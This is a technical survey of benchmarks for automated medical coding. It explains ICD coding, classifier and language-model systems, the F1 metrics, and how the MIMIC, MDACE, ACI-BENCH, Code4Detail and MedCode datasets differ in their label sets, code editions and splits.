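# Benchmarks for medical coding models: comparing systems across label sets, code editions and data splits

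## Medical coding, and the classifiers and language-model systems that do it

Medical coding translates the notes of a hospital stay into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a hierarchy that the World Health Organization maintains. The United States has its own versions, ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for hospital procedures. An older version, ICD-9-CM, covered both, and much research data still uses its codes. Trained coders do the work by hand or with the help of software. Researchers have long tried to automate it, and they mostly compare their systems on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of public datasets from one Boston hospital.

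In US hospitals, coding starts after the patient has gone home. In the usual workflow, as described in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025), staff fill in the electronic record during the stay and the attending doctor writes a discharge summary at the end. A coder then reads the record and assigns ICD codes, which place the case in a diagnosis-related group, a class of cases with its own payment rate. Medicare, the federal insurance program, makes a single payment per case. The amount depends on the group, subject to certain adjustments, according to a July fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026). According to CMS's *ERRATA* (2026) for the current grouping software, the group depends on the principal diagnosis, the procedures, the patient's age, sex and discharge status, and any secondary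 diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity, so missing one secondary diagnosis can change what Medicare pays the hospital.

*A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists public health surveillance, research and clinical decision-making as uses of medical codes besides billing. A hospital that wants to know how many patients with a given illness received appropriate care, for example, has to count codes.

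### What a coder does

The code lists for the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026 contain 74,879 diagnosis codes (Unbound Medicine, *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, 2027) and 79,258 procedure codes (CMS notice). A single stay needs only a small number of them. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with 2,296 diagnosis codes in total, or about 15 per note. They chose the sample to include many rare codes, so the average over all stays may differ a little. A professional takes about half an hour to code an inpatient case, according to earlier research cited in *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025).

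An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters, which show its position in the hierarchy from left to right. In A22.7, A indicates the chapter on infectious diseases, A22 is the category for anthrax, and 7 narrows it to anthrax sepsis. Some codes need a seventh character for the type of encounter. For example, S72.141D is a particular fracture of the right femur at a follow-up encounter with routine healing, and the code is invalid without the D.

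Coders start with the Alphabetic Index because related conditions are scattered across the code hierarchy. Motzfeldt and colleagues give the example of the word "sepsis", which occurs 39 times across several chapters. Under "sepsis", the index lists A22.7 for "anthrax" and T81.44 for "postprocedural". The coder then checks the Tabular List, which is the full hierarchy with its notes, because the index often gives only part of a code. T81.44 needs a seventh character, so for an initial encounter the coder fills the empty sixth place with an X and writes T81.44XA. Notes in the Tabular List also rule out some pairs of codes and require others. For example, a "code first" note means that the underlying disease must be listed before its manifestation, so a code for Parkinson's disease comes before the code for the dementia it causes.

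Coders also follow official rules, which fill 121 pages in the current edition of the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), published by CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Many of these rules determine which conditions can be coded. If a hospital doctor's final diagnosis is "probable" pneumonia, the coder codes pneumonia, but the same wording in an outpatient clinic would not justify the code. Coders don't separately code symptoms that routinely accompany a disease. They code secondary diagnoses only if these affected the patient's care through evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay or extra nursing. The principal diagnosis goes first. It is the condition that doctors, after studying the case, find chiefly responsible for the admission.

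Most of this is look-up, but deciding whether an old condition affected care takes judgment, and two competent coders could disagree about it.

### Fixed-label classifiers

Most automatic systems so far treat medical coding as multi-label classification. The developer fixes a list of codes, called the label set, and trains a model to predict whether each code applies to a note. This fixed-label classifier learns from past notes and their reference codes, the codes the dataset attaches to each note.

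The characteristic component is label-wise attention, in which the model computes a separate set of weights over the words of the note for each code. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) introduced the idea to the field with CAML, a convolutional network. Later models kept the attention but changed the layers beneath it. The best known, PLM-ICD, is still the usual strong baseline. Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022) designed it around a pretrained language encoder, which converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that reflects its context. Such encoders had done badly at coding for several reasons, and the design addresses each of them.

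A MIMIC-III note averages about 2,000 tokens, but an encoder typically accepts only 512. PLM-ICD therefore cuts the note into consecutive segments, encodes each one separately, and joins the results into a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ with one column per token. To handle the vocabulary of clinical notes, it uses an encoder already pretrained on biomedical and clinical text instead of general prose.

The size of the label set was the hardest. A standard text classifier squeezes the whole document into one summary vector and predicts everything from that. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the result was tolerable for 50 codes and poor for nearly 9,000. PLM-ICD instead borrows the attention of an earlier model called LAAT:

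$$\mathbf{Z} = \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{H}), \qquad \mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}), \qquad \mathbf{D} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{A}^{\top}$$

Here $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ are matrices of learned weights. Row $i$ of $\mathbf{A}$ belongs to code $i$ and spreads a total weight of one over all the tokens of the note. The row for a diabetes code might put most of its weight on "metformin" and "insulin", and the row for a fracture code on a line from the X-ray report. $\mathbf{D}$ then holds a separate summary of the note for every code, $\mathbf{D}_i$, and the model compares each summary with a learned vector $\mathbf{L}_i$ for that code:

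$$p_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \mathbf{L}_i, \mathbf{D}_i \rangle)$$

The score $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The system outputs every code whose score exceeds a decision threshold, without marking a principal diagnosis. Yock and colleagues, for example, ran PLM-ICD with a threshold of 0.45. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the scores of reference codes fall towards 0 and the scores of all other codes rise towards 1.

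The model scores every code in the label set for every note, so lowering the threshold makes it output more codes. A code outside the label set has no row in $\mathbf{W}$ and no vector $\mathbf{L}_i$, so the model cannot output it, however plainly the note describes the condition. Motzfeldt and colleagues point out that label sets drawn from MIMIC hold about a tenth of ICD-10-CM. Adding the missing codes would not help, because the weights for a code that never occurs in training stay untrained. Ji and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which a model derives a code's vector from the code's written description or its place in the hierarchy.

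### Language-model systems

A large language model writes its codes out as text. According to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), the main difference from classifiers is that a generative model has to recall each code from a very large taxonomy, so it can omit a rare code even when the note contains the evidence for it. Much of the engineering in language-model systems goes into helping the model find codes it would otherwise miss.

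The simplest system is a single prompt containing the note and an instruction to code it. The developer may add a list of permitted codes. Motzfeldt and colleagues did this for their baseline, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, by including the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in the test dataset. They estimate that the full ICD-10-CM would take more than a million tokens, so it would not fit as easily. Without a list, the model relies on what it learned in training and may write codes that do not exist.

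A workflow breaks the job into steps in a fixed order. Code Like Humans, the system of Motzfeldt and colleagues, follows the procedure that Britain's National Health Service teaches its coders, with four calls to the same model under different instructions:

1. The model copies out the snippets of the note that may justify a code. For each snippet, a search program fetches the ten index terms closest to it in meaning.
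2. The model picks the fitting terms, and the index entries for those terms yield candidate codes.
3. Given the note, the candidates and the guidelines for the relevant chapters, the model narrows the candidates down.
4. The model applies the notes from the Tabular List, to remove codes that exclude each other and put the rest in order.

The system draws its candidates from the index, so it can in principle output any of the 70,000-odd codes. But because its steps run in a fixed order, an early mistake can carry through to the end. *MedDCR* (2025) instead uses a language model to design the workflow. The model assembles the steps from a library of tools (one checks whether a code exists, another searches the Tabular List) and may create new ones.

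In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Yock and colleagues built one with nine tools. Five are for searching, one each for the index, the drug table, the table of neoplasms, the index of external causes such as falls, and the codes beneath a given heading. A sixth retrieves the full Tabular List entry for a code, and a seventh retrieves the guidelines by section. The eighth submits the codes and rejects any that no search has returned, which blocks invented codes. The ninth supplies suggestions from PLM-ICD, and the researchers switched it off in most configurations. The agent stops when it submits its codes or reaches a limit of 200 turns, 200 tool calls or ten minutes.

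The label "agentic" does not reliably indicate how a system works. Motzfeldt and colleagues use it for Code Like Humans. Yock and colleagues test the same system under the name CodeSeeker and correctly class it as a workflow, since the order of its steps never changes.

In one case from Yock and colleagues, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 coded the record of a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen. A scan had shown inflammation around the appendix and in the nearby bowel. The discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis", and the history included obstructive sleep apnea. The agent searched the index for all three conditions and chose K35.80 for the appendicitis because the note mentioned no peritonitis. It then looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses and coded both bowel conditions as if doctors had confirmed them. (The guidelines' separate rule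 for "either/or" diagnoses fits "vs." better and leads to the same two codes.) It added G47.33 for the sleep apnea but did not code the raised white cell count, which it treated as part of the inflammation. The run took 14 tool calls and 80 seconds.

The reference codes for this note are K35.80 and K52.9, the code for colitis. Sleep apnea is not among them, presumably because nobody treated it during the stay. Yock and colleagues call the agent's choice defensible, but it counts as an error in scoring.

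### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts by sorting codes into true positives (TP), which the system output and the reference contains; false positives (FP), which only the system output; and false negatives (FN), which only the reference contains. Precision is the share of the output that is correct, recall is the share of the reference that the system found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

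The appendicitis case has two true positives, one false positive and no false negatives. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

A test set has many notes and many codes, so somebody has to decide how to combine them. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all codes and computes a single F1 from the totals. Macro-F1 computes an F1 for each code $c$ in the label set $C$ and takes the plain average:

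$$F_1^{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_c TP_c}{2\sum_c TP_c + \sum_c FP_c + \sum_c FN_c}, \qquad F_1^{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} F_{1,c}$$

Suppose the label set has five codes and the test set has two notes. The first note is the appendicitis case. The second is invented and has reference codes for sleep apnea, hypertension and type 2 diabetes, of which the system misses only the diabetes code.

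| Code | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K35.80, appendicitis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| K52.9, colitis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| G47.33, sleep apnea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| I10, hypertension | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E11.9, type 2 diabetes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | |

Micro-F1 is 8/10, or 0.80. Macro-F1 is 3.67/5, or 0.73. If we add 98 notes whose only code is hypertension, and the system codes them all correctly, micro-F1 rises to 0.99. Macro-F1 stays at 0.73 because hypertension already had a perfect score and the diabetes code is still at zero. Frequent codes dominate micro-F1, while macro-F1 gives every code equal weight.

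### Same dataset name, different scores

PLM-ICD has a micro-F1 of 0.48 in one of the tests by Motzfeldt and colleagues. In the main test by Yock and colleagues, it has 0.66 on common codes and 0.23 on rare ones. Both tests use the same model design and notes from MIMIC. So when two papers report different scores on "MIMIC", the model may not be the only difference between them.

Papers on medical coding models may use different releases of the MIMIC database, count different codes, follow different editions of ICD, or hold out different notes for testing. They may also set the threshold differently or average over different things. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard benchmark because the field had no widely accepted one. Huang and colleagues even give two sizes for the MIMIC-III label set in the same paper, 8,921 codes on one page and 8,922 on another.

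## The public benchmarks and the task each one sets

In most datasets for medical coding, a system reads a discharge summary, or all the notes from a hospital stay, and returns every code that applies. In one Chinese dataset, it returns only the main diagnosis. In another group of tests, it receives a phrase such as "chest pain" and picks the single code that fits. Researchers call all of these tasks medical coding and score them with F1 or accuracy, so the scores look comparable even when the tasks are quite different.

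### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-III covers patients admitted to critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to PhysioNet, which distributes it, the database includes laboratory results, discharge summaries, scan reports and billing data with ICD-9 codes. MIMIC-IV covers intensive care and emergency patients from 2008 to 2019, and its later stays have ICD-10 codes.

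A coding benchmark pairs each discharge summary with the codes the hospital recorded for that stay. The hospital's coders worked from the full chart, but the public release contains only part of it, so the summary doesn't support every recorded code. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider this problem serious enough to use MIMIC-IV only for training and test on other data.

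The best-known benchmark, MIMIC-III full, comes from the 2018 CAML paper. Nguyen and colleagues count 52,726 discharge summaries and 8,922 distinct codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), a study of models that generate codes as text, reports 52,723 summaries and 8,929 codes. Differences this small hardly affect scores. They arise because researchers may not share the notes, so each team rebuilds the dataset from the database with its own copy of the scripts.

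MIMIC-III top-50 keeps only the 50 most frequent codes, so it doesn't test how well a system assigns rare ones. Each note has about six of these codes. The benchmark also has far fewer notes than the full MIMIC-III benchmark: 8,066 for training, 1,573 for validation and 1,729 for testing.

In 2023, two groups independently built benchmarks from MIMIC-IV, and readers can easily confuse them. Joakim Edin and colleagues released theirs with *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), for which they retrained earlier classifiers under identical conditions. They found that several models had performed poorly because of weak configurations and badly sampled test sets. Their MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV sets exclude codes with fewer than ten examples. This leaves 3,681 codes for MIMIC-III, according to *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label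 Embeddings* (2024), or about two-fifths of the full list. The ICD-10 part of their MIMIC-IV data has 122,279 summaries, according to its dataset page, *MIMIC-IV ICD-10*. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports a split of 88,988 notes for training, 13,360 for validation and 19,931 for testing, which adds up to the same total.

Nguyen and colleagues kept every code, however rare. They matched 331,669 hospital admissions with their discharge summaries and separated them by code edition. MIMIC-IV-ICD9 has 209,359 notes and 11,331 distinct codes (11,311 in one passage of the paper). MIMIC-IV-ICD10 has 122,317 notes and 26,096 codes. Seven admissions have codes from both editions.

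There are also top-50 versions, which differ in size from MIMIC-III top-50. The ICD-10 version has 104,077 training notes, almost thirteen times as many, so a higher score on it may reflect more training data rather than a better model.

Papers that use the same split can also have different label sets. *Beyond ICD Codes* uses the split by Edin and colleagues but restores the rare codes and keeps only diagnoses, which gives 122,304 notes and 16,155 codes. (Since the total given above is 26,096 codes, roughly 10,000 of the codes in MIMIC-IV-ICD10 must be procedures.) A paper that reports results on "MIMIC-IV with ICD-10" may therefore have used any of three label sets on almost the same notes.

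Studies of language-model systems often test them on a small sample of notes because running them on every note would take too much computing. *KREL* (2026), for example, uses 500 randomly drawn MIMIC-IV notes whose code frequencies are similar to those of the whole dataset. A system would probably score lower on Yock and colleagues' 150 notes, which have many rare codes.

### MDACE and the coded ACI-BENCH

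Two smaller datasets have codes that experts assigned for research. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to recode MIMIC-III charts and mark the words that justified each code. Two coders coded 302 charts under the rules for inpatient hospital bills. Two others coded 52 of those charts for professional fees, the bills for doctors' services. Those bills also use Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a separate list of procedure codes from the American Medical Association.

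The inpatient and professional-fee parts of MDACE set different tasks. Inpatient charts have 11 codes on average, and professional-fee charts have 31. The inpatient coders only had to mark enough evidence to support each code, which came to about 13 passages per chart. The professional-fee team marked all the evidence for each code, about 107 passages per chart.

The coders worked in ICD-10, and a program then converted their codes to ICD-9, so researchers can use the charts with models trained on either edition. The inpatient part has 1,024 distinct ICD-10 codes, which convert to 918 ICD-9 codes. It mostly tests diagnosis coding, because more than 37% of the charts lack operative notes, which the coders needed to assign procedure codes.

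MDACE also differs from the MIMIC benchmarks in its input. Its coders read progress notes, consultations and other eligible documents as well as the discharge summary. An inpatient chart averages 19,372 tokens, roughly ten times as many as a MIMIC-III discharge summary. The discharge summary contains 87% of the marked evidence for inpatient coding, so a system that uses only the summary misses little. For professional fee coding, the summary contains only 28% of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues join all of a patient's notes into one long document, which seems the fairest interpretation of the task.

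Motzfeldt and colleagues chose MDACE for its human-verified evidence and its ICD-10-CM codes, and it has since become a common test for language-model systems. Its main weakness is its small size. The inpatient part has 3,414 code assignments, or fewer than four per distinct ICD-9 code, so macro-F1 depends on a few charts. The test portion is even smaller, since Zhang and colleagues used 181 MDACE documents for training.

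All the MDACE charts come from the test portion of MIMIC-III full, so they aren't in the training data of a classifier that uses the same split. Edin and colleagues chose new test notes for their MIMIC-III split, so some MDACE charts are probably in its training data.

The second dataset covers outpatient visits. ACI-BENCH began as a test for software that writes up a doctor's visit. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) added ICD-10-CM codes to 207 ACI-BENCH notes, with 67 for training, 20 for validation and 120 for testing. Two experts coded each note, and an arbitration step resolved their disagreements. Each note also comes with candidate codes marked as right or wrong, for a separate task in which a model only checks codes proposed by another system.

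These notes are short. Zhang and colleagues reproduce one in which a patient hit her arm on a pole while playing tennis. The doctor diagnoses a sprained right wrist and recommends ice and a painkiller. The only reference code is S63.501A, for an unspecified sprain of the right wrist at an initial encounter.

Outpatient coders also follow a different rule on "probable" diagnoses, so a classifier trained on MIMIC's inpatient records has learned the wrong rule for outpatient notes. PLM-ICD reached an F1 of only 0.25 on the coded ACI-BENCH. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to its inpatient training and note that many of its wrong codes were closely related to the right ones.

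Researchers using either dataset decide which codes are candidates. In *KREL*, for example, some tests allow only the codes that occur in the benchmark, and others allow all of ICD-10-CM.

### Code4Detail and two older sets

In *Travel on the ICD Tree*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built Code4Detail, a Chinese benchmark for agents. It has 560 inpatient records covering 434 common diseases, and the system must assign each record one code for the primary diagnosis. The codes come from a Chinese national standard and have more detailed endings than those in the international ICD-10.

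In one example, doctors removed a polyp from a patient's duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The discharge diagnosis is "polyp", which leads to K31.702 in the chapter on digestive diseases. But the pathology report describes an adenoma, which is a benign tumor, so the right code is D13.200 in the chapter on neoplasms. The researchers favored records like this, in which the history of the illness doesn't just repeat the diagnosis.

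The evaluation covers seven language models, each run with four methods and scored by accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best result, 43.75% (245 of the 560 records), when run as an agent that moves up and down the code hierarchy. With a simpler method, in which the model ranks 40 codes from a search, it reached 40% and used about 32,000 tokens per record, compared with 408,000 for the agent. The comparison includes no fixed-label classifier.

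Because each record has only one code, the task leaves out most of what makes a hospital stay hard to code, such as deciding which secondary conditions to code. But it does test the choice of principal diagnosis, which the usual MIMIC scores don't measure.

Two older sets are smaller. *A Shared Task Involving Multi-label Classification of Clinical Free Text* (Pestian et al., 2007) used about 2,000 radiology reports from a children's hospital and only 45 ICD-9-CM codes. CodiEsp, a shared task from 2020, used 1,000 published case reports in Spanish with codes from Spain's edition of ICD-10. Both tasks differ too much from coding a US hospital stay for their scores to show how well a system would do that work.

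### MedCode

*MedCode* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, is the broadest ranking of current language models, and it uses private data from 2,755 de-identified hospital stays. For each stay, a model receives the discharge summary, progress notes and consultation notes, and must list the primary and secondary diagnoses as ICD-10-CM codes. The benchmark excludes procedure codes. It also excludes codes for pregnancy and childbirth, because de-identification had made them unreliable.

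Two certified coders independently coded every record, then resolved their differences together. They could use Codify, a professional look-up tool, but no AI model. The models seem to have had less help than the coders, since Vals AI describes a prompt but mentions no look-up tools.

The leaderboard of October 29, 2026 has 107 entries, all of them language models. Some models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. A selection:

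| Rank | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63.57 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.06 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.80 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 | 56.07 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.92 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.51 |
| 13 | GPT 5.1 | 52.73 |
| 19 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.80 |
| 29 | GPT-6 Astra | 48.49 |
| 55 | GPT 5.4 (highest effort) | 41.29 |
| 107 | Command A+ | 19.72 |

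Newer models often rank below older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is almost 14 points behind Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra is four points behind GPT 5.1. With 2,755 records, a 14-point gap is not chance, and Vals AI doesn't explain it. One possible cause is that the limit of 30,000 output tokens cut off some of Opus 5.5's answers. Opus 5.5 used about 46,000 tokens per record, apparently including the notes themselves, while Opus 5 used about 19,000. Extended reasoning made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 49.13% with it and 48.24% without.

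Most errors were omissions. The models did better on primary than on secondary diagnoses and seldom confused the two. They did well on common physical conditions such as type 2 diabetes and hypertension, but worse on depression and other mental disorders. The best models still did poorly when Vals AI compared only the three-character category, so wrong final digits were not the main problem.

Vals AI calls the score "accuracy" but gives no formula. One of its charts sorts diagnoses into correct, mismatched (a primary diagnosis listed as secondary, or the reverse) and missing. The chart has no category for unnecessary codes. If the headline score also ignores them, it is closer to recall than to F1. The appendicitis answer in the earlier example, with both reference codes and one extra, would then score 100%, although its F1 is 0.8, and a model could raise its score by listing more codes.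 The 63.57% therefore can't be reliably compared with a classifier's micro-F1 on MIMIC.

The table below compares the main datasets in which a system codes a whole note or record. "Credentialed" means that researchers need approval and a signed data-use agreement.

| Dataset | Source | Notes | Distinct codes | Code edition | Annotators | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III full | Boston hospital, critical care | 52,726 | 8,922 | ICD-9-CM | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
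| MIMIC-III top-50 | Same | 11,368 | 50 | ICD-9-CM | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-III, cleaned (Edin) | Same | About 52,700 | 3,681 | ICD-9-CM | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV ICD-10, cleaned (Edin) | Boston hospital, intensive care and emergency | 122,279 | Only those with 10 or more examples | ICD-10-CM and PCS | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV-ICD9 (Nguyen) | Same | 209,359 | 11,331 | ICD-9-CM | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
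| MIMIC-IV-ICD10 (Nguyen) | Same | 122,317 | 26,096 | ICD-10-CM and PCS | Hospital coders | Credentialed |
| MDACE, inpatient | MIMIC-III | 302 charts | 1,024 | ICD-10, converted to ICD-9 | Two professional coders | Codes open, notes credentialed |
| MDACE, professional fee | MIMIC-III | 52 charts | 734, with CPT | ICD-10 and CPT, ICD-10 converted to ICD-9 | Two professional coders | Codes open, notes credentialed |
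| Coded ACI-BENCH | Outpatient visits | 207 | – | ICD-10-CM | Two experts per note | Open |
| Code4Detail | Chinese hospital | 560 records | 434 diseases | Chinese ICD-10 | Medical records staff | Open for academic research |
| MedCode | US hospital stays | 2,755 stays | – | ICD-10-CM | Two certified coders per record | Private |

### Synthetic notes

Some developers have a language model write the notes instead of using patient records. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), at the health technology company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, did this in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. They reduced real documents to descriptions of their structure and style, without any patient details. They then picked an ICD-10-CM code at random, added others that could plausibly occur with it, and had a model write a note that fit those codes.

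A second step produced the reference codes. For each line of the note, a search program fetched candidate codes and a language model chose the ones the line supported.

The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 95% of the data and held back 5%. On held-out synthetic notes, F1 rose after training from 0.18 to 0.70 for exact ICD-10-CM codes and from 0.19 to 0.74 for CPT codes.

The gain is large, but the test is easier than coding a real chart in at least two ways. The writing model started from a set of codes, so its notes are likely to include evidence for those codes that a real discharge summary may leave out. The training and test notes also come from the same process, so the trained model can learn patterns specific to the program that assigned the codes. Experts reviewed a subset of the notes, but they only approved or rejected existing codes, so any condition the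 program overlooked would stay uncoded. The results make a good case for synthetic training data, but a test on MDACE would help show how well the model codes real notes.

### Finding the code for a short phrase

Other well-known tests don't use a clinical note. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush and colleagues (2024) gave models the description of a code and asked for the code. The models of the time did badly. Cook and colleagues report that exact-match accuracy in studies like this was usually 30% to 45%, and that the output included many invented codes. The Soroush study measured models' recall of the code list and is now mainly of historical interest.

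Kwan answered it in the same year with *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools*. In that test, a search program retrieved candidate codes for each of 100 medical terms, and the model ranked them. Cook and colleagues describe the accuracy of such systems on single terms as near-perfect. The main difference between the two papers, whose titles seem contradictory, is that Kwan's model could look up codes.

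*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. The test uses 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a search engine for codes. Its label set is the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories. For each phrase, the engine searched 73,563 labeled terms. A language model then received the top 10 to 200 results and chose one code, or none if nothing fitted.

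The best of the 33 models, GPT-4.5-preview, reached an F1 of 0.874. Always taking the first search result gave 0.804, so the search engine accounted for most of the best model's score. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without search results. Adding them raised its score by 0.27 to 0.31, which was still below the score from taking the first search result.

An F1 of 0.87 on this test can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.60 on MIMIC. Each phrase in this test already names the condition and needs at most one code. A system that codes a whole note has to find every condition in about 1,500 words and decide which ones to code. In the appendicitis case, the agent gave obstructive sleep apnea the right code, G47.33, and would have passed a phrase test. It lost a point because the reference coder had left the condition out.

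Errors also compound across the steps. Suppose a system finds 80% of the conditions that need a code and picks the right code for 85% of those. Its recall on the whole note is 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68. That figure does not include errors where the system coded conditions it should not have coded.

The two F1 scores don't even use the same formula. In note-level scoring, a wrong code counts twice: the wrong code is a false positive and the missing right one is a false negative. de Almeida and colleagues count it only once, as a false positive. For them, a false negative is a case in which the model gives no answer although the search results contained a right one. The first-result method always gives an answer, so it has no false negatives, and its score of 0.804 corresponds to 294 right answers out of 437:

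$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 294}{2 \times 294 + 143} = 0.804$$

With one right code per phrase, note-level scoring would add 143 false negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 294}{2 \times 294 + 143 + 143} = 0.673$$

The same answers therefore score 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the definition. Phrase tests are still useful for comparing search engines or checking one step of a workflow.

### Access rules and the choice of models

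To obtain MIMIC notes, researchers complete a training course, apply for credentialed access and sign a data-use agreement. They may not share the notes, so *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* provides its code and splits but no notes. Cheng and colleagues published the MDACE codes with the position of each piece of evidence, and a script that retrieves the evidence text from the user's own licensed copy of the notes.

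The same rule restricts the use of commercial language models, because pasting a note into a public chatbot or sending it through a provider's standard API shares it with another company. Researchers usually either run an open-weight model on their own computers or use a cloud service that guarantees not to keep or review the text. Classifiers such as PLM-ICD avoid this problem because they run on a single graphics card in the laboratory.

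Some studies still use commercial models on MIMIC data. Yock and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on MIMIC-IV notes, and Zhang and colleagues tested workflows based on GPT-5 on MDACE. The rule also isn't the only reason studies use small models. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* covers only two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers cite a lack of computing power.

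Still, testing many commercial models is much easier on notes without such terms. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 language models from three companies on the coded ACI-BENCH, and Vals AI ranks more than 100 entries on its own data. But classifiers need many thousands of coded notes for training, and MIMIC is the main public source. So the tests that include both PLM-ICD and a leading commercial model are small: 150 notes from MIMIC-IV, the MDACE charts and the outpatient notes of ACI-BENCH.

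## Full, filtered and top-50 label sets

Anyone who builds a benchmark from MIMIC has to decide which codes to include. The full label set keeps every code in the dataset. Edin and colleagues' filtered set drops codes with fewer than ten examples. The top-50 set keeps the 50 most frequent codes and discards any note that has none of them.

Codes outside the label set are also removed from the reference codes. Suppose a MIMIC-III patient has ICD-9 codes for atrial fibrillation (427.31), type 2 diabetes (250.00) and an aneurysm of an abdominal artery (442.84). In the top-50 version, only the first two remain. The note still describes the aneurysm, but missing it doesn't lower a system's score.

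### What each rule removes

Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, counted the codes in the benchmark by Edin and colleagues before and after filtering. The table combines their counts with top-50 figures from Gan and colleagues for MIMIC-III and from Nguyen and colleagues for MIMIC-IV. The last two columns show approximate scores against the full set for a hypothetical system that perfectly assigns every code in the label set and no others. Codes outside the label set score zero.

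| Dataset and rule | Distinct codes | Code occurrences kept | Notes kept | Highest micro-F1 on full set | Highest macro-F1 on full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, full | 8,925 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-III, ten or more examples | 3,681 | 98% | Nearly all | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| MIMIC-III, top 50 | 50 | 34% | 94% | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| MIMIC-IV ICD-10, full | 26,085 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
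| MIMIC-IV ICD-10, ten or more examples | 7,942 | 98% | Nearly all | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| MIMIC-IV ICD-10, top 50 | 50 | 32% | 94% | 0.48 | 0.002 |

The micro-F1 column follows from the share of code occurrences that each rule keeps. The imaginary system has a precision of 1, and its recall equals that share, $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad r = 0.339 \;\Rightarrow\; F_1 = 0.51$$

CAML scored 0.539 on MIMIC-III full in 2018. A system that predicted the top 50 codes perfectly and no others would have scored lower.

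*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, the paper that introduced CAML, similarly calculates that perfect coding of only the 500 most frequent codes would give a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052. Solving the formula for $r$ shows that these 500 codes account for about 73% of code occurrences.

Gan and colleagues measured how well the most frequent codes cover MIMIC-III. The top 50 make up 33.92% of all code occurrences, and 93.95% of stays have at least one of them. But every stay has at least one code outside the top 50, which the benchmark ignores. Even the top 800 codes include all the codes for only 20.48% of stays, because a stay has about 16 codes on average and a single uncommon one prevents full coverage. When Gan and colleagues kept only the first diagnosis of each stay, coverage by the 50 most frequent codes was just 8% higher.

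The top 50 codes depend on the hospital unit as well as the patients' illnesses. *AnEMIC* (Kim, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common code in MIMIC-III is 401.9, for high blood pressure, with 20,046 stays. Codes for inserting a catheter into a vein, inserting a breathing tube and feeding through a tube are also near the top, as expected in intensive care. The fiftieth code still applies to 2,619 stays, or about one in twenty.

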